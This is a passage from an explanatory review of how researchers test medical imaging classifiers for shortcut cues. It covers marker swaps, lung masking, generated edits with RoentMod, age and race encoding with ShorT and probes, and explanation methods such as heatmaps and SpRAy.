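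Ruling out alternatives hadn't shown which cue the classifier used, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. They swapped the patches containing the left-right markers between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Pasting in any patch might change a network's prediction, so they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker had, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. These results come from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can change a prediction but not how often it does.

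A model could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease, because some spurious cues also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from new hospitals. The patients' position in the frame also differed between positive and negative images in both collections. Since half the performance had already disappeared, and some of the rest could come from such cues, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

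Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is easier to see in an X-ray than the air. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that supplies X-rays of treated patients, but it would miss patients who had just arrived in the emergency department. Testing at more hospitals would not reveal this fault if they all supplied X-rays of treated patients. The test would need images taken before treatment.

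Developers can also check a dataset for cues before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that cue. The networks detected sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check shows which cues are available to a model, but not whether the model uses them.

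### Hiding the lungs

Masking needs no guess about the cue, only knowledge of where a doctor would look. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They looked at five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Using outlines of the lungs that another program had drawn, they made five versions of every image:

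1. the complete image
2. the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
3. the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
4. only the lungs
5. only the rectangle around the lungs

The rectangles are there because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their size and shape. A rectangle hides the shape, but it also hides relevant structures such as the heart.

Sourget and colleagues trained a separate set of models on each version and tested all of them on every version. Training and testing on images without lungs measures how much information about the diagnosis the rest of the image contains. Training on complete images and testing on images without lungs comes closer to measuring what the model uses.

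The classifiers could still predict the conditions when the lungs were hidden. When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for pleural effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 in all five versions. The lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole rectangle blacked out. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues predicted the conditions from only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which gave AUCs of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs therefore held more information about these conditions than those three facts did.

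A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 images, some complete and some masked. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2 of them. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. The networks were evidently using information that a doctor would not normally use. Some of that information could still be a real effect of disease, since illness can change a person's posture or body shape.

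For all five conditions, the models trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis were close to or below 0.5.

A network may fail on images of lungs against a black background simply because they are unlike its training data, so poor performance on them does not show that these models ignored the lungs. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of complete and masked images, using a similarity measure on which identical representations score 1. Images without lungs scored 0.90 and images with only the lungs scored 0.76, so blacking out the lungs changed the network's representations less than blacking out everything else. Relevant signs can also lie just outside the lung outline, because effusion collects around the lungs. When Sourget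 and colleagues widened the visible area around the lungs, the AUCs rose until they were close to those for complete images.

Their test on outside data gives another reason not to read too much into a drop in score. On X-rays from NIH, the models trained on images without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they relied on cues specific to the Spanish images. The models trained only on the lungs did no better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.60, so restricting a model to the right part of the image did not make it work at another hospital. Models trained on complete images did best for most conditions, with scores of up to 0.72.

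### A spurious cue in the right place

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow called the cup. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone is not. The dataset, Chákṣu, has 1,345 photographs taken with three types of camera.

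The AUCs gave no reason for suspicion, because they were about what a model that relies on the disc, as it should, would produce. With the same masking in training and testing, the models scored 0.68 on complete photographs, 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc blacked out, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc blacked out.

The researchers then changed the size of the mask in one class at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged, the AUC of the model trained on discs rose to 1.0. Enlarging the black patch in the glaucoma photographs also improved the AUC of the model trained without discs, up to a point. Both models used a large disc as a sign of disease. Normal disc size varies between populations, so such a model could make more mistakes in a population that was rare in its training data.

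The models in this experiment were trained on masked photographs, where the edge of the mask makes the size of the disc unusually obvious, so a model trained on complete photographs might rely on size less. Enlarging the visible area also uncovers a ring of tissue around the disc, so size was not the only thing that changed. Still, the experiment shows that masking can't separate disc size from the ratio of cup to disc, because both occupy the same part of the photograph.

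Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influence a prediction most, have the same limitation. Both features would light up the disc.

Masking is more informative when the mask covers only the suspected cue. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) built a program that removes writing from X-rays and fills the gap with plausible background. They used it to test classifiers that determine the direction of the X-ray beam, which technicians often write on the image. A classifier trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the writing was removed. Classifiers trained on images without writing did well with or without it. The program left some or all of the writing in 2.7% of the images and wrongly altered part of the lungs in about 0.5%, usually because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

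### Adding one finding to a real X-ray

Writing on an X-ray is easy to remove because it lies on top of the image, but testing whether a classifier confuses one disease with another requires adding a disease without changing anything else. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, which takes a real chest X-ray and a short description, such as "left upper lobe mass", and produces a version of the same X-ray with that finding.

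RoentMod reuses RoentGen, an image generator that other researchers had made by training Stable Diffusion further on X-rays from a Boston hospital. It edits an image in four steps:

1. It compresses the X-ray into a smaller set of numbers.
2. It adds random noise to those numbers. A strength setting between 0 (no change) and 1 (maximum change) controls the amount, and Cooke and colleagues used 0.4.
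3. It removes the noise in stages, steering each stage towards the description.
4. It expands the result back into an image.

The noise affects the whole X-ray, so the generator redraws all of it, but the noise is too weak to erase the patient's anatomy. Some other tools, such as RadEdit, change only an area that a person has marked. RoentMod is faster to use because nobody has to mark an area, but it can make unintended changes anywhere in the image.

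Cooke and colleagues had a radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist check the edits. They edited 100 X-rays with no reported finding in eight ways each, which made 800 images. Each reader assessed 400 without knowing the descriptions. The readers considered 745 images (93%) realistic. For six of the eight descriptions, they saw the requested finding in 89–99% of the images. They saw emphysema in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped these two from the later tests.

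The 2025 preprint of *RoentMod* acknowledged that the readers had seen no real images for comparison, which might have made the results too favourable. The 2026 version added another round with 504 real and 504 edited images mixed together. The readers rated 97% of the edited images as realistic.

The test compares a classifier's predictions for a real X-ray with its predictions for the edited version. If the edit adds only a lung mass, the score for a lung mass should rise and the score for a hernia should stay about the same. Because classifiers' probability scales differ, Cooke and colleagues converted each score to its percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection. They then took the median change in percentile for each combination of added finding and predicted finding.

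They tested four public models. Two come from TorchXRayVision, a library of X-ray classifiers. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, are foundation models, trained on broad data for many possible uses.

| Model | Training data | Change in scores for findings that the edit did not request |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision (NIH) | NIH images | Smaller than in the version trained on more data |
| TorchXRayVision (All) | Four public collections | Large for every finding after adding a mass, effusion, oedema or an enlarged heart |
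| ElixrB | A public collection and about 650,000 private images | Large for every finding; pneumonia and oedema rose by 58–75 percentile points |
| Ark+ | Six public collections | Smallest overall, but adding a mass raised the other findings by 20–58 points |

Both foundation models also tended to report oedema (fluid in the lungs), whatever the edit had added. Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably use the presence of one disease as a cue for others. This would mean that they give patients who look sick higher scores for every disease. Training on more data did not reliably prevent this, since the TorchXRayVision model trained on four collections reacted more to the edits than the one trained on a single collection.

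### Enlarged hearts that the edit did not request

The conclusion depends on each edit adding only one finding, but the edits often added others too. Readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to add oedema, which makes medical sense because heart failure is a common cause of fluid in the lungs. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited to add each of the other findings, and oedema in 46% of the images edited to add an enlarged heart.

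If an edit for a lung mass also enlarges the heart, a classifier that raises its score for an enlarged heart is correct. Cooke and colleagues removed edited images that readers had called unrealistic, and images with an unintended disease outside the eight they were studying. An enlarged heart is one of the eight, so images with an unintentionally enlarged heart stayed in. The researchers also compared the models' probabilities with how often readers had seen each combination of findings. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it applies to averages and not to individual images.

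A large median rise in the heart score can't come only from a minority of edited images with obviously enlarged hearts. Suppose that 40% of the images edited to add a mass also show an enlarged heart. A perfect classifier would raise its heart score for those images and leave it unchanged for the other 60%, so the median change (the middle value when the changes are sorted) would be zero.

Heart size is a matter of degree, which weakens this argument. RoentMod may widen the heart slightly in nearly every image, with readers calling it enlarged only past some threshold. The heart in the middle image would then also be wider than in the original, and a good classifier should respond to that. The readers did not assess the 100 original X-rays, so their study doesn't show how often they would have seen enlarged hearts in those.

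The differences between the models are better evidence, because all four were tested on the same kinds of edited images. If the changes in score were correct responses to unintended findings, the most accurate classifier's scores should have changed most. Ark+ was more accurate than ElixrB on real X-rays from the same Boston collection, with AUCs of 0.86 against 0.81 for an enlarged heart and 0.83 against 0.79 for oedema. But its scores changed less overall in response to the edits, so at least some of the change in ElixrB's scores was probably a mistake.

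An enlarged heart also can't justify a higher hernia score, but it could mislead a researcher about why the score rose. If RoentMod adds a mass and the heart changes too, the classifier may be reacting to either change. Either reaction would be a fault, but a developer would need to know which one occurred to fix it.

The changes are hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, the percentile scale can make small changes in probability look large. Suppose a classifier gives nearly all healthy patients a hernia probability of about 0.1% and many sick patients about 0.3%. An edit that moves a patient from 0.1% to 0.3% could raise the percentile by 50 points, although no doctor would act on either number. Second, some increases are reasonable even when the edit is perfect. Fluid around a lung can hide pneumonia, and a patient with one heart or lung problem is more likely to have another.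 A classifier that estimates probabilities should take both into account, unless its task is only to report what is visible.

Finally, the test compares a real image with a generated one. Generators can leave traces that people don't see, and a classifier might respond to them, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the pixels changed only in the expected part of the body. That would be reassuring, but it is hard to reconcile with the enlarged hearts.

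### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also used RoentMod to train a new classifier. They generated 10,000 healthy X-rays, edited each one in many ways, and combined 136,000 of the resulting images with real ones from 20,000 NIH patients. For each finding that a description had not mentioned, they used the rate at which readers saw it as the label. For example, if readers saw an enlarged heart in 40% of the images for some description, each of those images would get a heart label of 0.4. This made unrequested enlarged hearts less of a problem in training than in testing.

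The new classifier did better than TorchXRayVision (NIH), which had learned from real NIH images only. The AUCs on NIH images and on PadChest, which neither model had used in training, were:

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
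| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

These gains don't show that the classifier improved *because* it stopped relying on other diseases. Of the 64,628 NIH images that Cooke and colleagues used, only 191 show a hernia, 268 oedema and 586 pneumonia. The edited images added roughly 16,000 examples of each. The three rarest findings improved the most on NIH images, which suggests that the extra examples were at least part of the reason. RoentGen was also trained on the Boston X-rays, so the edited images brought in information from a second hospital. A fairer test would compare this classifier with one trained on the same number of generated images that were not edited versions of one another.

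When Cooke and colleagues repeated the editing test on the new classifier, most of the unwanted changes had disappeared. It still overestimated pneumonia when they added a mass, and heart enlargement when they added oedema. But RoentMod had produced both the training and test images, so the classifier may have learned to handle RoentMod's edits in particular.

Nearly every sick patient in the edited training images had one requested disease, and the classifier also began to underestimate a finding when another was present. This could harm hospital patients, many of whom have several diseases at once. An editing test that adds only one finding at a time to healthy X-rays would not measure how often the classifier misses a second disease.

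### When an edit counts as evidence

A change in a prediction is evidence about a feature only if the edit changed that feature and nothing else that the classifier could use. The measured change is

f(edited image) − f(original image),

where f is the classifier's score. It combines the effect of the requested finding with the effects of any unrequested finding and any trace of the generator. A control edit can remove some of this. The tester runs the same X-ray through the generator with a description of a healthy chest, and uses the result in place of the original:

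f(image with the added finding) − f(image redrawn as healthy).

Suppose the pneumonia score rises by 40 percentile points when the generator adds a mass, but by 25 points when it only redraws the healthy chest. Then only the remaining 15 points can count as evidence about the mass. DeGrave and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared the marker with random patches. Redrawing the healthy chest doesn't control for other changes that the generator makes only when it adds a disease, and the enlarged hearts may be one of these changes.

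For those, the readers' assessments are more useful. A tester could keep only the images in which readers saw the requested finding and no other, then check whether the unwanted changes remain. For a mass, a hernia, pneumonia or effusion, removing images with an enlarged heart would leave 50 to 65 of the 100 edited images, and also removing those with oedema would leave fewer. That is enough to detect changes as large as ElixrB's but probably not small ones. For oedema, only about 8 of the 100 would be left, so the tester would have to make many more edited images. Having readers also assess the original images, without knowing which were edited, would provide the missing baseline.

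Editing tests are therefore more convincing for some cues than for others. Swapping a printed marker changes a small patch, and anyone can confirm that the rest of the image is identical. Adding a disease changes tissue whose normal appearance varies between patients, and even specialists disagree about the result. In the second round of readings, the two readers agreed poorly on oedema, the finding that both foundation models reported most readily. A regulator could accept a provider's marker swap after doing little more than checking the pixels. For an edited disease, the regulator would also need evidence about the editor from readers the provider did not choose.

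## Age and race in medical images: testing whether encoded information is used

A tester can swap a printed marker on an X-ray without changing the rest of the image, but can't edit a patient's age that way, because age affects the bones, heart and lungs throughout the image. Age also changes the probability of many diseases, so a classifier may be right to use it. Sex and race raise similar problems. Neural networks learn to detect all three from medical images without being trained to, and finding this information in a network doesn't show that the network misuses it.

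### How much the images reveal

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

Researchers could not find a simple explanation for how networks recognise race in X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Networks still recognised race after a filter had removed so much detail that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. A developer therefore can't hide a patient's race by covering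 part of the image, as one might cover a hospital's tag.

Other kinds of image may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less well, and apparently did so by relying on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

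Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the results show that the information is available to a diagnostic model. They acknowledge that they established no new racial disparities in performance. From disparities found in earlier studies, they still conclude that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability". Such use is a plausible explanation for the disparities, but their experiments did not test it.

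### Why a probe proves little

To look for an attribute inside a diagnostic model, a tester usually uses a probe, like the simple classifiers that Badgeley and colleagues used to identify which scanner took a hip X-ray. The tester freezes the network and trains a new last layer to predict the attribute from the embedding, the list of numbers that the rest of the network produces for each image.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed four networks for race on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The AUC for distinguishing Black patients from the others was 0.78 with a disease classifier trained on all patients, 0.79 with one trained only on White patients, and 0.78 with a network trained to recognise everyday objects, without any medical images. Even a network with random weights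 gave 0.67. The everyday-object network can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, so a successful probe is no evidence that a disease classifier uses race in diagnosis.

A network can encode race without using it. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a disease score of w·z. If the average embeddings of two racial groups differ by v, their average scores differ by w·v. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the groups differ only in the second, and w = (1, 0). A probe could separate the groups perfectly because it learns its own weights, yet race would have no effect on the disease score.

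Glocker and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's error rates differed between groups because the patients differed. When they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, the differences in how often the classifier wrongly called patients healthy almost disappeared. A difference remained for pleural effusion, which the classifier detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients. Its false-alarm rate for pleural effusion was also lower for Black patients, at 18% against 21% for White patients. Neither the probe nor the error rates could show whether the classifier's encoding of race caused these differences.

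### Training 125 versions of a model

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, which Brown, Tomasev and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2023, presents a more direct test called ShorT. It changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the model's fairness changes as well. For effusion and age, the steps are:

1. Add a second output to the classifier that predicts the patient's age from the same embedding.
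2. Scale the second output's influence on the shared part of the network by a factor λ. At each training step, the shared part moves in the direction −(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age), where L is the error of each output and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. A positive λ makes the embedding more informative about age and a negative λ makes it less informative. At zero, the model is the ordinary classifier.
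3. Train models with 25 values of λ between −0.1 and 0.1, using five random seeds for each. This makes 125 models.
4. Freeze each model and train a probe to predict age. The probe's average error in years measures the encoding, and a smaller error means stronger encoding.
5. Measure how unfair each model's predictions are.
6. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8, rank the others by age error and by unfairness, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

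The correlation is informative only if the intervention varies the encoding widely. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The ordinary effusion classifiers had an error of about 11.9 years, and changing λ moved the error across most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6. Other interventions, such as Group DRO, could replace the second output.

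Brown and colleagues measured unfairness with a quantity called separation, which describes how error rates change with age. Among patients who have effusion, they fitted the log-odds that the model detects it as a₁ + b₁ × age. Among patients without effusion, they fitted the log-odds of a false alarm as a₀ + b₀ × age. Then

separation = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2.

A score of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. Each formula compares patients with the same true diagnosis, so a model is not penalised for reporting more effusion in older patients if more of them have it. But the formulas assume a steady trend, so a model that did badly with both the youngest and the oldest patients could still score close to zero.

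A separation of 0.02 multiplies the odds by e^(0.02 × 10), or about 1.22, over a ten-year difference in age. Brown and colleagues describe this as a 22% change in performance, which makes it sound larger than it is. If a model detects effusion in 80% of patients at one age, a 22% increase in the odds raises that to 83%.

### Effusion, enlarged hearts and acne

Brown and colleagues dropped selected patients from the NIH training set to make two altered versions, to see whether the test responds to a stronger link between age and effusion. In the biased version, patients with effusion were much older than the others, and in the balanced version the two groups had nearly equal average ages. They also applied the test to race in a classifier of enlarged hearts trained on CheXpert, and to age in a classifier of skin conditions.

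| Condition and attribute | Link in the training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | Patients with effusion 3.1 years older | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | Patients with effusion 11.2 years older | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | Patients with effusion 0.1 years older | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | In 19.8% of Black and 11.5% of White patients | 0.469 | Below 0.001 |
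| Acne and age | Patients with acne 18.6 years younger | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The correlations of −0.668 for age and 0.469 for race both mean that models with stronger encoding tended to be less fair. The signs differ because the age probe is scored by its error, which falls as encoding gets stronger, while the race probe is scored by AUC, which rises.

Brown and colleagues found that, as with the pneumonia models, the stronger link raised performance only on test data with the planted age gap. The ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.901 on this biased data, compared with 0.882 for the original classifier on the original data.

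A probe alone would not have revealed the difference between the biased and balanced data. Among models with an age error of 8.5–9.5 years, which encoded age about equally strongly, the average separation was 0.0384 for the biased data and 0.0016 for the balanced data. By this measure, the models for the biased data were 24 times as unfair.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, give more weight to encoding. They compared many models trained for the same task and found that those that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax to 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". Their models differed in general training settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately. ShorT targets the encoding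 itself, so its correlations are better evidence of a causal link, although changing λ can also affect how well a model diagnoses the disease.

Brown and colleagues estimated how often ShorT gives a wrong answer by using handwritten digits with a small coloured square as the cue. When colour had little connection with the label, the test indicated a shortcut in 3 of 50 runs, close to the 5% expected by chance. When the connection was strong, it indicated one in all 50. These error rates are for the easy cases, where the connection is either very weak or strong.

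The results for other chest X-ray labels were mixed. In the original data, the test found no link between age encoding and fairness for atelectasis. For the label "abnormal", it found a significant link in the opposite direction: models that encoded age more strongly were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier may have made too little use of age. A regulator who looked only at the p-value would have mistaken this link for evidence of a shortcut.

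### What the acne result leaves open

The skin classifier was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, at least five times that of the ordinary effusion classifier. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause, because the correlation with age encoding was not significant. Other explanations may be that acne looks different in older patients, for example, or that the training data contain too few cases.

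The evidence doesn't rule out a shortcut. A correlation of −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075 implies that about 100 models were left in the analysis. With that many models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.36 to 0.02, which includes −0.224, the value that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

Two features of the experiment also made a link harder to detect. Many values of λ barely changed the encoding of age, according to the preprint's supplement. The test set had only 1,925 patients, compared with 17,723 for effusion, so the estimates of separation were noisier.

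A statistically significant correlation can still be weak, because the p-value depends on the number of models and a tester can always train more. With 100 models, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to reach significance, but with 1,000 models 0.07 would be enough. Even a strong correlation doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does, since unfairness could rise very consistently with encoding and still be tiny in every model.

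### Who decides what counts as a shortcut

Because age can be a legitimate predictor, Brown and colleagues redefine a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. They let the user of the test decide how much improvement counts as considerable.

For race and enlarged hearts, the choice between fairness and performance hardly matters. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary classifier and performed just as well, so even someone who put performance first would have a reason to prefer them. For effusion and age, reducing the encoding made models slightly fairer but lowered their AUC. If AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.86 while separation fell from 0.011 to 0.006, a provider might say that the higher AUC justifies using age, and a group representing older patients might disagree. More data would make the estimates more precise but would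 not resolve that disagreement.

The minimum AUC can also affect the correlation, because it determines which models remain in the analysis. Brown and colleagues used 0.8 for effusion, which they call arbitrary, and 0.7 for the other two chest X-ray labels, where ordinary models scored lower. The models that encode age least show what happens without it, but they often perform worst, so a high minimum tends to remove them. Brown and colleagues recommend consulting subject experts and patient groups about the measure of fairness. For a licence, the regulator would also need to fix the minimum performance and the acceptable loss before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a provider could try several combinations and report one that its model passes.

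### Testing without retraining

Regulators often have only query access, meaning they can submit images and see the predictions. With a test set that records patients' ages, this is enough to calculate separation. But ShorT also requires the provider's training data and code, attribute labels for the training patients, and the computing power for 125 training runs. Its result applies to the training procedure rather than the particular copy that the provider submits, and copies trained with different seeds can rely on a cue to different degrees.

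If the provider shares embeddings as well as predictions, a regulator can try removing an attribute from them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six existing networks, which other researchers had trained on everyday, biomedical or chest X-ray images, and 230,697 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, trained a new classifier on the remainder and measured the fall in AUC, averaged over ten findings:

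| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read from the embeddings therefore mattered least to the predictions. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in these falls. A regulator could calculate such associations without access to the model and use them to decide which attributes to test first.

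Removing race barely changed the AUC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of that gap is probably sampling noise, since each group's average AUC across all findings was between 0.752 and 0.767.

These small effects don't prove that race is harmless in a finished product. A non-linear network could still recover race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. The new classifier could make up for the missing attribute with related features, so the submitted classifier may use the attribute even if the test shows that a classifier doesn't need it. Kim and colleagues also left the networks frozen, whereas developers commonly train them further for a specific task.

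Running several detectors on the same embeddings can still mislead if some of them produce false positives. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors, including probes, clustering methods and fairness measures. On CheXpert, 6–8 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network that produced the embeddings, and 6–7 flagged age and race. But three of the 13 also flagged every set of random data with no planted signal. Without those three, 3–5 of the remaining 10 flagged sex and 3–4 flagged age and race.

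Even these counts may be too high. A fourth detector, which looks at how information is spread across the embedding, always raised a false alarm on random embeddings of 512 numbers. RAD-DINO, one of the networks in the study, produces 768 numbers per image. Excluding all four unreliable detectors leaves nine, and only one of those flagged race in RAD-DINO's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images.

The probes in this comparison found sex in most of the networks but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a more complicated, non-linear way. A simpler explanation is that they had too little data, with fewer than 1,300 race-labelled images from MIMIC-CXR and 2,000 images from CheXpert. Kim and colleagues also used linear probes on MIMIC-CXR, but with about 182,000 images for race, and reached an average AUC of 0.83.

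On artificial data, a rule that required at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms. It found planted differences of half a standard deviation but missed those of 0.2 standard deviations. Three detectors always flagged, so the rule in effect required only four of the other nine to agree. All 12 test for signs that a network encodes an attribute or treats groups differently, so Cajas and colleagues caution that a detection doesn't establish that the model relies on the attribute. A regulator could use the toolkit to choose models for closer examination, but agreement among more detectors still wouldn't show that a model uses the attribute.

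## Looking for unknown cues with explanation methods

To swap a hospital's tag, compare groups or vary how strongly a model encodes age, a tester must first suspect that the tag, the group or age might matter. Explanation methods try to show what a trained model's predictions depend on, so in principle they could expose a cue that nobody had suspected. They owe much of their reputation to one such discovery. Delzer and Bender recount how Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

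### Heatmaps and SpRAy

A heatmap gives every pixel a score for its contribution to one prediction. A common way to calculate these scores is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a neuron's score R_j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

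where z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. Suppose the output for "horse" is 10 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it. They receive 7.5 and 2.5, and LRP then divides those amounts among the neurons one layer down. The total stays at 10 all the way to the pixels. If the pixels of the copyright tag end up with 8 of the 10, the tag accounts for most of the score.

Each heatmap explains only one prediction. A model that relies on the tag can produce an innocent heatmap for a horse without a tag, so a tester might look through hundreds of heatmaps before reaching a revealing one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same study, sorts the heatmaps by similarity:

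1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Describe each heatmap by a few numbers, chosen so that closely linked heatmaps get similar numbers.
4. Group the heatmaps with similar numbers, either with a clustering algorithm or by eye on a two-dimensional plot.
5. Look at images from each group and work out what the model was using.

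Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, one where the model relied on the colour and one where it relied on the shape. A person still has to recognise that colour is not a good reason to call something a zero.

### Planting cues to test the explanations

A discovery like the horse tag shows that the method can work, but not how often it misses a cue. To measure that, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in the training data for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on images from the pre-puberty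 class. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but not the blur.

They then checked that each model had come to rely on its cue. To compute their spurious score, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured the share that moved into the cue's class. If adding the tag changes the model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class. They compared only these two kinds of model, so the results don't cover models that rely partly on a cue.

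They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps**, from four methods that all use gradients, which measure how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- **Concept scores**, from a method called TCAV. The tester collects images that contain a concept, such as a wrist or a tag, and trains a linear probe to distinguish their internal representations from those of other images. The score reflects how often a small change in the probe's direction makes a given class more likely.
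- **Training-example attribution**, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the model's error on the test image would change if a given training image had more or less weight.

A cue is known if the tester has named it before looking at any explanations. The tester can then choose images that contain the cue and ask for explanations of the class it goes with. If the cue is unknown, the tester may have only images without it. To measure how well heatmaps work in both situations, and how often they raise false alarms, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the visual similarity of pairs of heatmaps. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

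| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model on images with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown cue | Spurious and normal models on images without the cue | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on images with the cue | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

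The heatmaps generally marked the tag when the tester knew about it, but they failed to mark the blur even when the tester knew about it. They also tended to mark the tag in normal models, which did not use it. The similarity between those heatmaps and the ideal heatmap for a spurious model was 0.41–0.81. A bright patch over a tag is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the tag.

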